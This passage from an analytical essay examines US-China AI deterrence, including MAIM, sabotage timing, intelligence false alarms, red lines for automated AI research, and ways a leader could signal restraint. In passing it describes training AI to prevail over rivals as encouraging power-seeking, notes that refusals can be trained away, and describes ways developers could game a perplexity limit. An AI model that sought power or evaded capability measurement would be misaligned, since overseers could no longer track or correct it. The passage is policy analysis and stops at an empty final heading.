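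Custom could change. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect governments to become more tolerant of sabotage as they come to understand superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney emphasise that opinion would have to move a long way, since governments now see AI training as ordinary business and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Governments may also disagree about which projects the new custom covers, because almost every developer says its AI is meant to cure diseases and create wealth, but the same research could produce weapons.

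The moral argument also depends on whether the leader intends domination. Suppose the American company in the original example means its inclusive pledge and can keep it. On Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, its rivals would still be entitled to sabotage the project, because they cannot know this and because the company might lose control of its AI. That rule is understandable for frightened governments, but calling the project an act of war goes further by attributing an aggressive purpose to people who may not have one. The argument from loss of control is stronger here, because an accident could kill people in countries that had no say in the decision, even if the developer meant well.

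### Whether governments should encourage it

IAPS suggests comparing a successful MAIM regime with a nuclear war provoked by MAIM and with an uninterrupted American race to superintelligence. The value of either the regime or the race depends on the chance of making AI safe and on how good the resulting future would be. A successful regime would allow more time to make AI safe and lead to a future shared with China, whereas the race would lead to a future dominated by the United States.

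Suppose someone values an American-dominated future at 1, a shared one at 0.8, and both nuclear war and uncontrolled AI at 0. If developers have an 80% chance of making superintelligence safe after a slowdown and a 50% chance without one, a peaceful MAIM regime is worth 0.64 and an American race 0.5. This person should prefer MAIM as long as the risk that it leads to nuclear war is below about 22%. If the chance of success without a slowdown were 70%, the race would be worth 0.7, and they should reject MAIM even if it carried no risk of war. Someone who expected little good from American dominance would accept a far higher risk of war. Much of the disagreement about MAIM may therefore come from different views about AI safety and American power rather than about deterrence.

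The extra time might be less useful than this calculation assumes. *Against racing to AGI* notes that rival states in a deterrence regime would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and can police the other. Training systems to prevail over a powerful opponent could encourage them to seek power, one of the traits safety researchers most want to avoid. States would probably train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much worse MAIM would make this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about deterrence because they cannot tell whether it carries a greater risk of nuclear escalation than a race.

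They see more promise in combining deterrence with cooperation. Deterrence could gain time for negotiators and safety researchers, and an agreement could replace it before sabotage stopped working. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise think states will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage could supply one. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. Patell and Guest hope reassurance can keep rivals from becoming fearful enough to consider preventive conflict.

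These approaches are partly compatible, since a state can promise not to attack a restrained project while reserving the right to act against a dangerous one. But they conflict over how vulnerable AI projects should be. A government would leave its data centres within a rival's reach if it followed MAIM, but make them as hard to disrupt as it could if it followed RAND. The first policy is much more dangerous to adopt alone, because a country that left its data centres exposed while its rival hardened its own would give up protection without gaining any leverage.

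## What rivals can see and where they would draw the line

A rival that means to sabotage a leading project, under MAIM or on its own initiative, has to decide when. If China acts years before an American project could produce superintelligence, it may waste its best cyberweapons on something the developer can rebuild, or start a war over a project that would have failed anyway. If China waits until the system works, it may no longer be able to stop it. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state receives noisy reports about another state's weapons programme. In that model, the strong state's estimate of how soon the programme will succeed predicts an attack better than the programme's existence does.

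### False alarms and misses

In the earlier example, where A's chance of winning a war jumps from 30% to 80%, B can get 0.56 of the pie a year by attacking now and at most 0.36 by waiting. Now suppose that the jump depends on a secret project that B isn't sure exists. If it doesn't exist, B can keep up to 0.76 by waiting. B therefore does better by attacking if it thinks the project is more than 50% likely to exist.

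Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has a project, and B's intelligence service misses 20% of real projects and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is none. In 1,000 situations, A would have a project in 200, of which the service would detect 160 and miss 40. It would also raise false alarms in 80 of the other 800. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is therefore 67% (160 out of 240), so B attacks, and one attack in three is a mistake. Without an alarm, the chance is 5%, so B waits and is occasionally wrong.

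A more sensitive service isn't always more useful. If reporting weaker evidence cut its miss rate to 5% but raised its false-alarm rate to 30%, an alarm would mean only a 44% chance that a project exists, and B would have no reason to act on it. False alarms also accumulate. With a 10% false-alarm rate and an independent report every quarter, a leader that never built anything would have a 72% chance of setting off at least one alarm in three years.

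B's initial suspicion matters as much as how reliable its spies are. If B had started at 5%, an alarm from the original service would have raised its estimate only to 30%, and B would have waited for more evidence. An inclusive pledge could therefore prevent a mistaken attack even if B only half believed it, provided it lowered B's suspicion enough before the alarm. Lower suspicion would also make B slower to react to a real project.

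### When the leader can hide its choice

A decides whether to start a secret project partly by considering how well B can see, but these figures treat the project as a chance event. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models A's decision. A can make a military investment that will shift power in the next period. Before the shift arrives, B either finds conclusive evidence of the investment or finds nothing, and then offers terms or attacks. The danger arises only when A's gain from investing unopposed would exceed the cost, because otherwise A has no reason to invest.

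In the running example, suppose the project costs A the equivalent of 0.15 of the pie a year. If A doesn't build, B's terms leave A with 0.24, the same as it could get from war. If A builds and escapes attack, it gets 0.64 − 0.15 = 0.49. If it builds and B attacks, it gets 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. Building is worthwhile only if A's chance of escaping attack is above 37.5%. So imperfect monitoring can deter A. If B would find evidence at least 62.5% of the time, and would attack whenever it did, A won't build and B has no reason to attack.

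Now suppose that when A builds, B finds evidence only half the time. If B attacked only when it found evidence, A would build. B would know this, so it would attack even when it found nothing. But if B always attacked, A would not build, to save the cost, and B would have no reason to attack. In the only stable outcome, neither side can predict what the other will do. With these numbers, A builds two-thirds of the time, and when B finds nothing, it attacks a quarter of the time.

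| What happens | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| A builds, and B finds evidence and attacks | 33% |
| A builds, and B finds nothing but attacks anyway | 8% |
| A does not build, and B attacks by mistake | 8% |
| A builds in secret and succeeds | 25% |
| A does not build and B does not attack | 25% |

The percentages can represent each side's uncertainty about the other, even though governments don't literally choose at random. That uncertainty leads to both the mistaken attacks and the successful secret build-ups.

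Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming. If attacking were worth 0.66 a year to B in the example, instead of 0.56, B would attack at a suspicion of 25%, and three-quarters of its attacks without evidence would hit a state that had built nothing. The same reasoning applies to MAIM, because a government needs less suspicion to justify cheap sabotage than to justify a war.

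### Whether it helps to know who is ahead

Better information can also make a race more dangerous. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states with different research capabilities compete to build a dangerous technology, and each chooses how much effort to put into safety. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety effort, and the better performer is more likely to win. The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety effort and otherwise causes a disaster for both. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely, where *η* measures how much it minds the rival's victory.

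The model also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. In an indecisive race, luck matters more, so a state gains little by cutting corners. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or their rival's as well. The race is never safer when states know only their own capability than when they know nothing, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. When states also know their rival's capability, a wide gap makes them compete less, since the one behind has little hope and the one ahead has room to be careful. If they find they are close, they cut back sharply on safety. Knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own in an indecisive race, but it can be more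 dangerous in a very decisive one between bitter rivals.

The extreme case, in which the better performer always wins, shows how strong the second effect can be. The leader's safety effort then equals its lead in capability divided by *η*, up to 1. If *η* is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety. The chance of disaster is 50% with a lead of 0.45 and 90% with a lead of 0.09.

The Cold War supplies an example of each effect. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had about 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information would have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, showed the United States that it was narrowly behind in a race it had not treated as urgent. Its own rushed launch failed that December,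 but it put a satellite into orbit the following month.

The disasters in this model are accidents, and neither state can attack the other. In an AI race, where attacks are possible, information that makes an accident less likely could also make sabotage more likely. A state that learns it is hopelessly behind has little reason to skip safety tests, but it also has the most reason to consider sabotage. Timing also matters. American scientists kept publishing important results on nuclear fission until about 1940, when a bomb began to look achievable. If AI follows that pattern, publishing what each side can do would be safest early on and most dangerous when two close rivals both think they know how to finish their projects.

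### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that MAIM relies too heavily on monitoring chips, computing power and data centres, which are the easiest things to watch. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply, and trade records give some idea of chip purchases. Rivals can also learn something from the movements of leading scientists, or from several of them stopping publication at the same time.

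Such evidence shows roughly how much a developer could do, but not what it is doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Arnold imagines a case in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and Washington mistakes this for a push towards superintelligence and activates its plans for sabotage.

Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data are much harder to see. American spies could therefore make the opposite error and miss a new design that puts China ahead. Arnold cites the precedent of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

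Evidence from Anthropic has since strengthened this part of the objection. The company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing used to train its models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so about 29,000 of them could do that much work in 100 days. The largest data centres hold many times that number of chips, so a rival that watched only those centres could miss a frontier training run elsewhere.

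A government that wrongly thinks a frontier model needs an enormous data centre will overlook smaller ones and underestimate what the leader can do with the chips it is known to own. It may also mistake every enormous data centre for a bid for superintelligence, including those that only serve customers.

Computing power still reveals something about an AI project. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Kaplan still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. A developer's total stock of chips may therefore be a better guide than the size of any one training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining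 compute-based AI policies* gives another reason to distrust a single figure. An operation used to train a model to reason seems to have improved it much more than one used in the earlier stage of learning to predict text.

Released models can also give a misleading picture. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report that appeared within hours of Kaplan's article, Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model was much more capable than the best one on sale. OpenAI had published similar data two weeks earlier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the error OpenAI's models make in predicting a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Outsiders could measure that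 acceleration only because OpenAI chose to publish the figures, about nine months after the acceleration began.

Arnold raises several further difficulties. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, often at several sites, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies can report it. A government that fears sabotage also has reason to spread false information that makes its AI look worse than it is. Khrushchev instead exaggerated Soviet strength in 1957, when he boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Even a rival that knows the leader is lying therefore has to work out whether the leader is overstating or understating its capabilities.

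As Hendrycks and Khoja say, poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, but a government that has promised to act on what it sees will be under more pressure to act on weak evidence than one that has not.

### Automated research as a red line

A red line is a step that one side warns the other not to take. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line. This is clear enough in the extreme case, where a huge fleet of AIs builds the next generation without human help, but developers approach that point gradually.

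In a simple model, research speeds up most when AI takes over the last few percent of the work. If AI does a share *f* of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, but to outsiders it would look like a minor change in how the laboratory works.

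It is already hard to tell how far along this path developers are. Between August and October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to staff and internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because the company would also have had good reason to use more computing power for experiments.

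Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by July. If evaluators working with the company can't be sure, a foreign intelligence service has little chance of knowing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

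David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI in April 2025, gives seven conditions for successful deterrence. It must be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The deterred state must believe that the deterring state has the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must outweigh what the deterred state could gain, and that state must care enough about costs and benefits to respond.

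Abecassis thinks the main flaw in MAIM is that it lacks a clear line that states can monitor. A ban on automated research takes effect as late as possible, when the permitted use of AI to write software may already be close to producing a decisive advantage. The leader could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack, much as A took 2% of the territory at a time in Fearon's model.

Moving the line back to the abilities that make automated research possible does not solve the problem. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training by giving it better tools. Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. States are supposed to get inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, yet they need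 inspections to know which projects are dangerous.

He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A rival can see both, and stopping them leaves time to respond, though it would delay some of AI's benefits. The idea looks weaker since Kaplan's disclosure. If a frontier model needs less computing power than outsiders thought, governments would have to set the limit lower, and keep lowering it as algorithms improve.

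A line based on measured performance has a different weakness, because the measurement can understate what a model is able to do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to let their models' prediction error fall below shared limits until they can understand and monitor the models better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea as one measure among several but warns that developers could evade it. A developer could train a model never to use the letter Z, for example, which would worsen its predictions of ordinary text while leaving it extremely capable. Kaplan notes that the measure also ignores everything a model learns in the later stage of training, when developers teach it to solve problems and write code.

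### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there would be time to react because, on most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If that proved wrong, states could use inspections to agree on earlier lines. They also argue that a threat can deter without an exact line, since laws often require "reasonable" behaviour without defining it and people still obey them. But they agree that a threat triggered by "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

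A vague line can make a leader more cautious. Suppose the leader has automated 80% of its research and thinks its rival's line is equally likely to be anywhere between 80% and 100%. Going to 85% then carries a one-in-four risk of crossing the line, and the leader might prefer to stop. If it knew the line was at exactly 95%, it would be tempted to go to 94%.

But this works only if the leader knows roughly where it stands and where the line might be. A leader that misjudged either could cross the line by accident, and its rival would probably take the mistake for defiance. The comparison with the law is also weaker than it looks, because courts gradually settle what "reasonable" means and an accused person can appeal to them.

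If talks between governments don't settle where the line is, Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, mild sabotage to signal that someone has crossed it. Covert sabotage is a poor signal because the target may mistake a sabotaged training run for an ordinary failure or blame the wrong party.

### The price of openness

A leader with nothing to hide could reduce its rivals' errors by showing them more, but the rivals could use much of what they learned to copy or attack the project. Arnold observes that spying to follow a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets. Inviting outsiders to inspect a project raises the same problem. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so a reader in Beijing has to trust an American evaluator's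 conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

Being able to copy the leader might reassure a rival that fears being left behind, because a smaller lead means a smaller shift in power. But the leader would lose the margin it might have used for safety. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two close rivals in a decisive race take the greatest risks. Burdette and Demelash think a leader may also be tempted to attack a follower that is catching up. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, which would have made algorithms public while monitoring every group of chips large enough to exploit them. Such monitoring becomes much harder if small groups of chips are enough.

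Openness also helps an attacker choose targets. Saddam Hussein had reason to keep inspectors out partly because they would have recorded where his weapons were. In the running example, B attacks if its suspicion is above 50%, so it waits while its suspicion is 40%. Suppose A opens its sites, which lowers B's suspicion to 30% but shows B where to strike and raises the value of an attack from 0.56 to 0.66. B's threshold for attacking then falls to 25%, so B attacks even though it is less suspicious of A than before.

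A leader can try to show how fast it is progressing without revealing its methods. The charts from OpenAI and Anthropic do this, since a curve of falling errors doesn't show how the models were built or where the work is done. But OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and Pachocki concedes that such figures are hard to compare between companies. A suspicious government would want to examine the models and data centres itself, which would also teach it the most about how to copy or disable them.

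## How a leader could make restraint believable

A rival that could watch everything in the leader's laboratories today would still not know how the leader will behave once it is much stronger. Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do to reassure its adversaries about this. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if its AI would make doing so easy. They consider two kinds of measure. A costly signal is an act that conveys a leader's intentions because a leader with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. Some also give the leader a reason to keep its word. A foreclosure guarantee removes the leader's ability to break its promise.

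### Two reasons to doubt a powerful leader

A penalty that looks severe today may mean little to a leader with superintelligence. Suppose the United States deposits a trillion dollars, about 3% of its annual output, with a neutral country and agrees to forfeit the money if it attacks a rival. If AI then doubles the American economy every year, the deposit will be worth only about 0.1% of annual output after five years, while the gain from dominating everyone else may have grown. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

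Intentions can also change, a difficulty called the type shift problem. An election can replace the people who made the promise, and those who keep their jobs may want different things once nobody can stop them. An official's record says little about how they would act then, because no official has ever held such power. Diplomats who meet every few months can renew their assurances and may notice a change in the other side's aims. But private assurances require no sacrifice, and a rival might notice the change only after it could no longer respond.

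### A game of signals

Patell and Guest analyse the problem as a game in four steps, adapted from models by Fearon and Powell. Chance decides whether the leader is restrained or aggressive, and only the leader finds out which. The leader then chooses a signal. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack or wait. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

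If the rival attacks, each side loses an amount *c*. If the leader later uses its advantage, the rival loses *L*, which is more than *c*. An aggressive leader gains *G* from doing so, while a restrained leader gains nothing. If the leader holds back, both sides get zero. Suppose *c* is 20, *L* is 100 and *G* is 60, and the rival sees a 40% chance that the leader is aggressive. Without a signal, the rival expects to lose 0.4 × 100 = 40 by waiting and 20 by attacking, so it attacks.

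A leader might try to prove its good intentions by giving up 10 at the start, whatever it does later. A restrained leader would do this to avoid losing 20 in a war. An aggressive leader would do it too, because it expects to gain 60 later, for a net gain of 50. The rival therefore learns nothing from the sacrifice and still attacks.

A larger sacrifice does not make restraint more believable. A restrained leader will give up at most 20 to avoid a war, but an aggressive leader will give up as much as 80, because being left alone saves it the 20 it would lose in the war and lets it gain 60 afterwards. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader from pretending would be far more than the restrained one would accept. An expensive mobilisation can show that a state is willing to fight over a disputed border, but here the aggressive leader has the most to gain from looking peaceful.

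The leader could instead accept a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. Suppose it loses nothing at first but will lose 70 if it uses its advantage against the rival. An aggressive leader would then get 60 − 70 = −10 by breaking its promise and zero by keeping it, so it would keep it. The rival still can't tell which kind of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to know. If the penalty were only 50, an aggressive leader would gain 10 by breaking its promise, and the rival would attack. The penalty therefore has to be at least as large as *G*.

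The political scientist Kai Quek distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, and the game gives a verdict on each.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays it | Example | Can it hold back an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Spending money to make a point | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A damaged reputation | Yes, if the cost exceeds the gain |
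| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the cost exceeds the gain |

A signal can reveal the leader's type in some cases. Suppose an aggressive leader also fears that a rival will catch up if it leaves its advantage unused, and counts this as a loss of 30. A penalty of 70 no longer deters it, because it would lose 10 by breaking its promise and 30 by keeping it. With a penalty of 85, it would lose 25 by breaking the promise and still lose 30 by keeping it, so it would rather lose 20 in a war now than accept the penalty. The rival could trust a leader that accepted this penalty, but would attack one that refused.

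The game also shows how serious the two obstacles are. If superintelligence raises an aggressive leader's gain from 60 to 600, a penalty of 70 no longer deters it. A restrained leader might also turn aggressive after the rival has decided to wait, so the rival will wait only if the chance of this is at most *c*/*L*, or 20% in the example. At 4% a year, the cumulative chance would exceed that limit in the sixth year.

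That formula treats every leader that turns aggressive as certain to break its promise, which is too pessimistic if the penalty is large. A leader that came to value domination at 60 would still hold back if it stood to lose 70. The rival needs to worry about leaders that would value domination at more than 70, so the penalty should be large enough to restrain successors who are more aggressive than the people who agreed to it.

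### Public promises and laws

The simplest way for a leader to commit itself to restraint is to promise it in public, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. The promise is more believable from a state with a record of restraint, which is a problem for the United States because it has twice bombed Iran during negotiations. American voters may also not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains by it. Other governments might no longer have the means to punish the United States.

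Congress could make a promise of restraint harder to break by requiring the president to consult lawmakers before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Presidents have found ways around existing limits on their war powers. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that American operations in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and the Trump administration argued that its 2018 strikes on Syria were too limited to count as war in the constitutional sense. A 2014 bill would have required consultation only for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it would not have covered an attack that machines completed in an afternoon.

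Covert action is even harder to supervise. In extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only eight members of Congress about an operation, and can keep renewing the secrecy. Patell and Guest suggest setting fixed deadlines and informing more members. They also want the government to appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and to bar the Pentagon from putting weapons developed with AI in its most secretive category of weapons programme. But special rules for such weapons might convince rivals that the weapons are coming.

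These measures would make an attack somewhat slower and politically harder. A rival could check that Congress had passed the laws, but it could not be sure that a president would obey them. Voluntary commitments are even weaker. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may make the companies more careful, but self-policing gives Beijing no way to penalise an American leader that turns aggressive.

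### Building limits into the technology

The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter. Patell and Guest suggest that developers write this principle into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI should behave. If every American AI system reliably refused to help overpower another country, that would be a foreclosure guarantee. But developers can't yet make such refusals reliable. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply train the refusals away, and the leader would have that access. So for now, a sovereignty rule is closer to a public promise than to a guarantee.

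Limits built into the chips would be harder to remove. Engineers have proposed hardware that would prevent AI systems from acquiring particular dangerous abilities, though it might take several years to develop. But an AI that is very good at science in general could still help invent a weapon. Limits broad enough to prevent this might also stop the AI from developing medicines and materials, which are much of the reason for building it.

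Some proposals would restrict the weapons instead. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that fire only after detecting an attack and so can be used only for defence. These would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, because otherwise it could attack with its other weapons. The leader might also fake an attack on itself to unlock the shields, and a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

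A simpler rule is easier to enforce. Engineers could program a missile to disable itself over a rival's territory, which would require detecting only the missile's location, not determining who had started the war. Locks on nuclear weapons already prevent unauthorised use, although they restrain individuals rather than the armed forces as a whole. But a geographical limit would do little to contain a cyberweapon, and a leader with superintelligence could probably use cyberweapons soonest.

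Automatic penalties would punish the leader for attacking rather than make an attack impossible. For example, a switch might cut power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The closest precedent is the "snapback" procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions formally returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

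A switch would not depend on governments in this way, but a rival that could fake evidence of a first strike could trigger it and shut down the leader's data centres. The leader would therefore want people to be able to override the switch. But if the leader's own officials could do so, the rival would have little reason to trust it.

### Chips held in another country

A leader could also place valuable property in escrow with a third party, which would keep or destroy it if the leader broke its promise. Money is poorly suited to this because the leader will eventually want it back, and an aggressive leader could wait for repayment before attacking. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. American companies could house many of them in a country over which Washington has little control and use them remotely. The deposit could then be permanent, because the companies would benefit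 from the chips without getting them back.

The host country would need to be willing and able to act against a superpower. If the United States had weapons good enough to overpower China, it might use the same weapons to recover the chips. The host could reduce this danger by being ready to destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, so that the United States would have to defeat two countries at once. Chips abroad may also be easier for others to attack, as Iran showed when it bombed Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

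The size of the deposit is the hardest part to settle. A deposit large enough to restrain an aggressive leader might be more than any American government would agree to, and the leader could build chips at home to replace those it deposited. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. But a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to avoid losing such treasures.

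No single measure is likely to be enough, so they recommend combining several. In the game, an aggressive leader might lose 15 from a damaged reputation, 30 from losing its chips and 20 from an automatic shutdown. The total of 65 slightly exceeds the 60 it would gain. But superintelligence could make all three penalties matter less at once, so adding more of them gives less protection than it seems to.

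### Verification and successor systems

Limits on American AI would reassure China only if it believed that the systems it knows about have those limits and that no secret ones exist. Inspectors could test a known system, but they might learn how to copy it, and they would need to be sure that nobody retrained it after they left. Ruling out a secret system is harder because it means accounting for large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.

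An AI with a limit today may also help to build systems that lack it. Patell and Guest consider an AI that would refuse to help develop any successor without the same limit. That limit would have to survive every later generation. If each generation had a 95% chance of inheriting it intact, its chance of surviving ten generations would be about 60%. A limit that nobody could remove would also prevent people from correcting mistakes in it.

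Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. A rival that doubted either point would need less persuading.

### Making the advantage smaller

All of these devices leave the leader with a decisive advantage and try to stop it from using that advantage. The alternative is to make the advantage smaller. Suppose the rival in the game could resist most of the leader's demands, so that it would lose only 40 to an aggressive leader instead of 100. A 40% chance of facing an aggressive leader would then mean an expected loss of 16, less than the 20 it would lose by attacking, so the rival would wait even without a promise.

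In his essay for RAND, Michael Mazarr combines both approaches in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment would let one country dominate. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, gather better intelligence, avoid falling far behind in AI and make its society harder to disrupt.

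Mazarr concedes that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. An American promise not to attack Chinese AI projects would address China's fear that the United States might use force to keep a monopoly, but it would not cover what the United States might do with a finished superintelligence. China's own promise would be hardest to believe just before an American breakthrough, when China would have the most reason to break it.

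Resilience affects a rival's decision more directly. Dispersed and well-protected American data centres make an attack less likely to succeed. China's resilience matters too, because a country that can keep its power grid and military communications working has less to fear from American superiority. The United States might therefore be safer if China could defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, though American officials may find this hard to accept.

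Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies almost entirely on resilience. They want the United States to avoid a strategic disaster during the transition to AGI, however it unfolds, and to keep as many options as possible open for afterwards. Resilience would make sabotage less rewarding for China, but would do little about China's fear of being dominated later, because the strategy doesn't limit American progress. American defences could even increase that fear if they seemed able to stop Chinese retaliation, as Reagan's missile defence plans alarmed Soviet leaders.

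### A wait before the next model

Slowing the leader could reduce the shift in power itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democratic countries, and finally an attempt at coordination with authoritarian ones. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait.

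Such a rule would have more effect as research sped up. If each generation of models could build the next in two weeks, a company could produce 26 generations in a year. With a 60-day wait for each generation, it could produce at most six. The company could still use older models for research during the wait, so development would not stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though with wide uncertainty.

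Anthropic has started with much less. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) that the company would adopt a 14-day wait, which might grow over time. Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds this hopelessly inadequate. If self-improvement takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level, as he assumes, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Lifland expects an even smaller delay of about two weeks before full automation. Anthropic also postponed a training run (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Lifland puts the postponement at six weeks but estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued.

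Whether a longer wait would reassure China depends on how it affects the gap between the two countries. Suppose China is six months behind and capability doubles every month. The American lead is then a factor of 2⁶ = 64. If the wait slowed the doubling to every two months and China remained six months behind, the lead would be a factor of 2³ = 8. China would also have more time to respond to each advance, and gradual shifts are generally less dangerous than sudden ones.

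But Amodei presents pacing as a way to make AI safer without giving up the American lead. He wants to keep export controls on chips, and he also supports three bills meant to restrain China (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If those measures put China further behind, they could cancel the reassurance that slower progress would provide. If the American lead were twelve months and capability doubled every two months, the factor would be back at 64.

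China would also need to know that companies were observing the wait, which covers what they do with a model inside their own laboratories. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to checking any commitment on pacing, and compares them with the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Evaluators chosen by American companies might satisfy Washington, but Beijing would probably want some of its own. The AI incident hotline that the White House has agreed to set up with China is a more modest step. It could help the two governments tell an accident from an attack, but would not show either how quickly the other was advancing.

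### A verified halt

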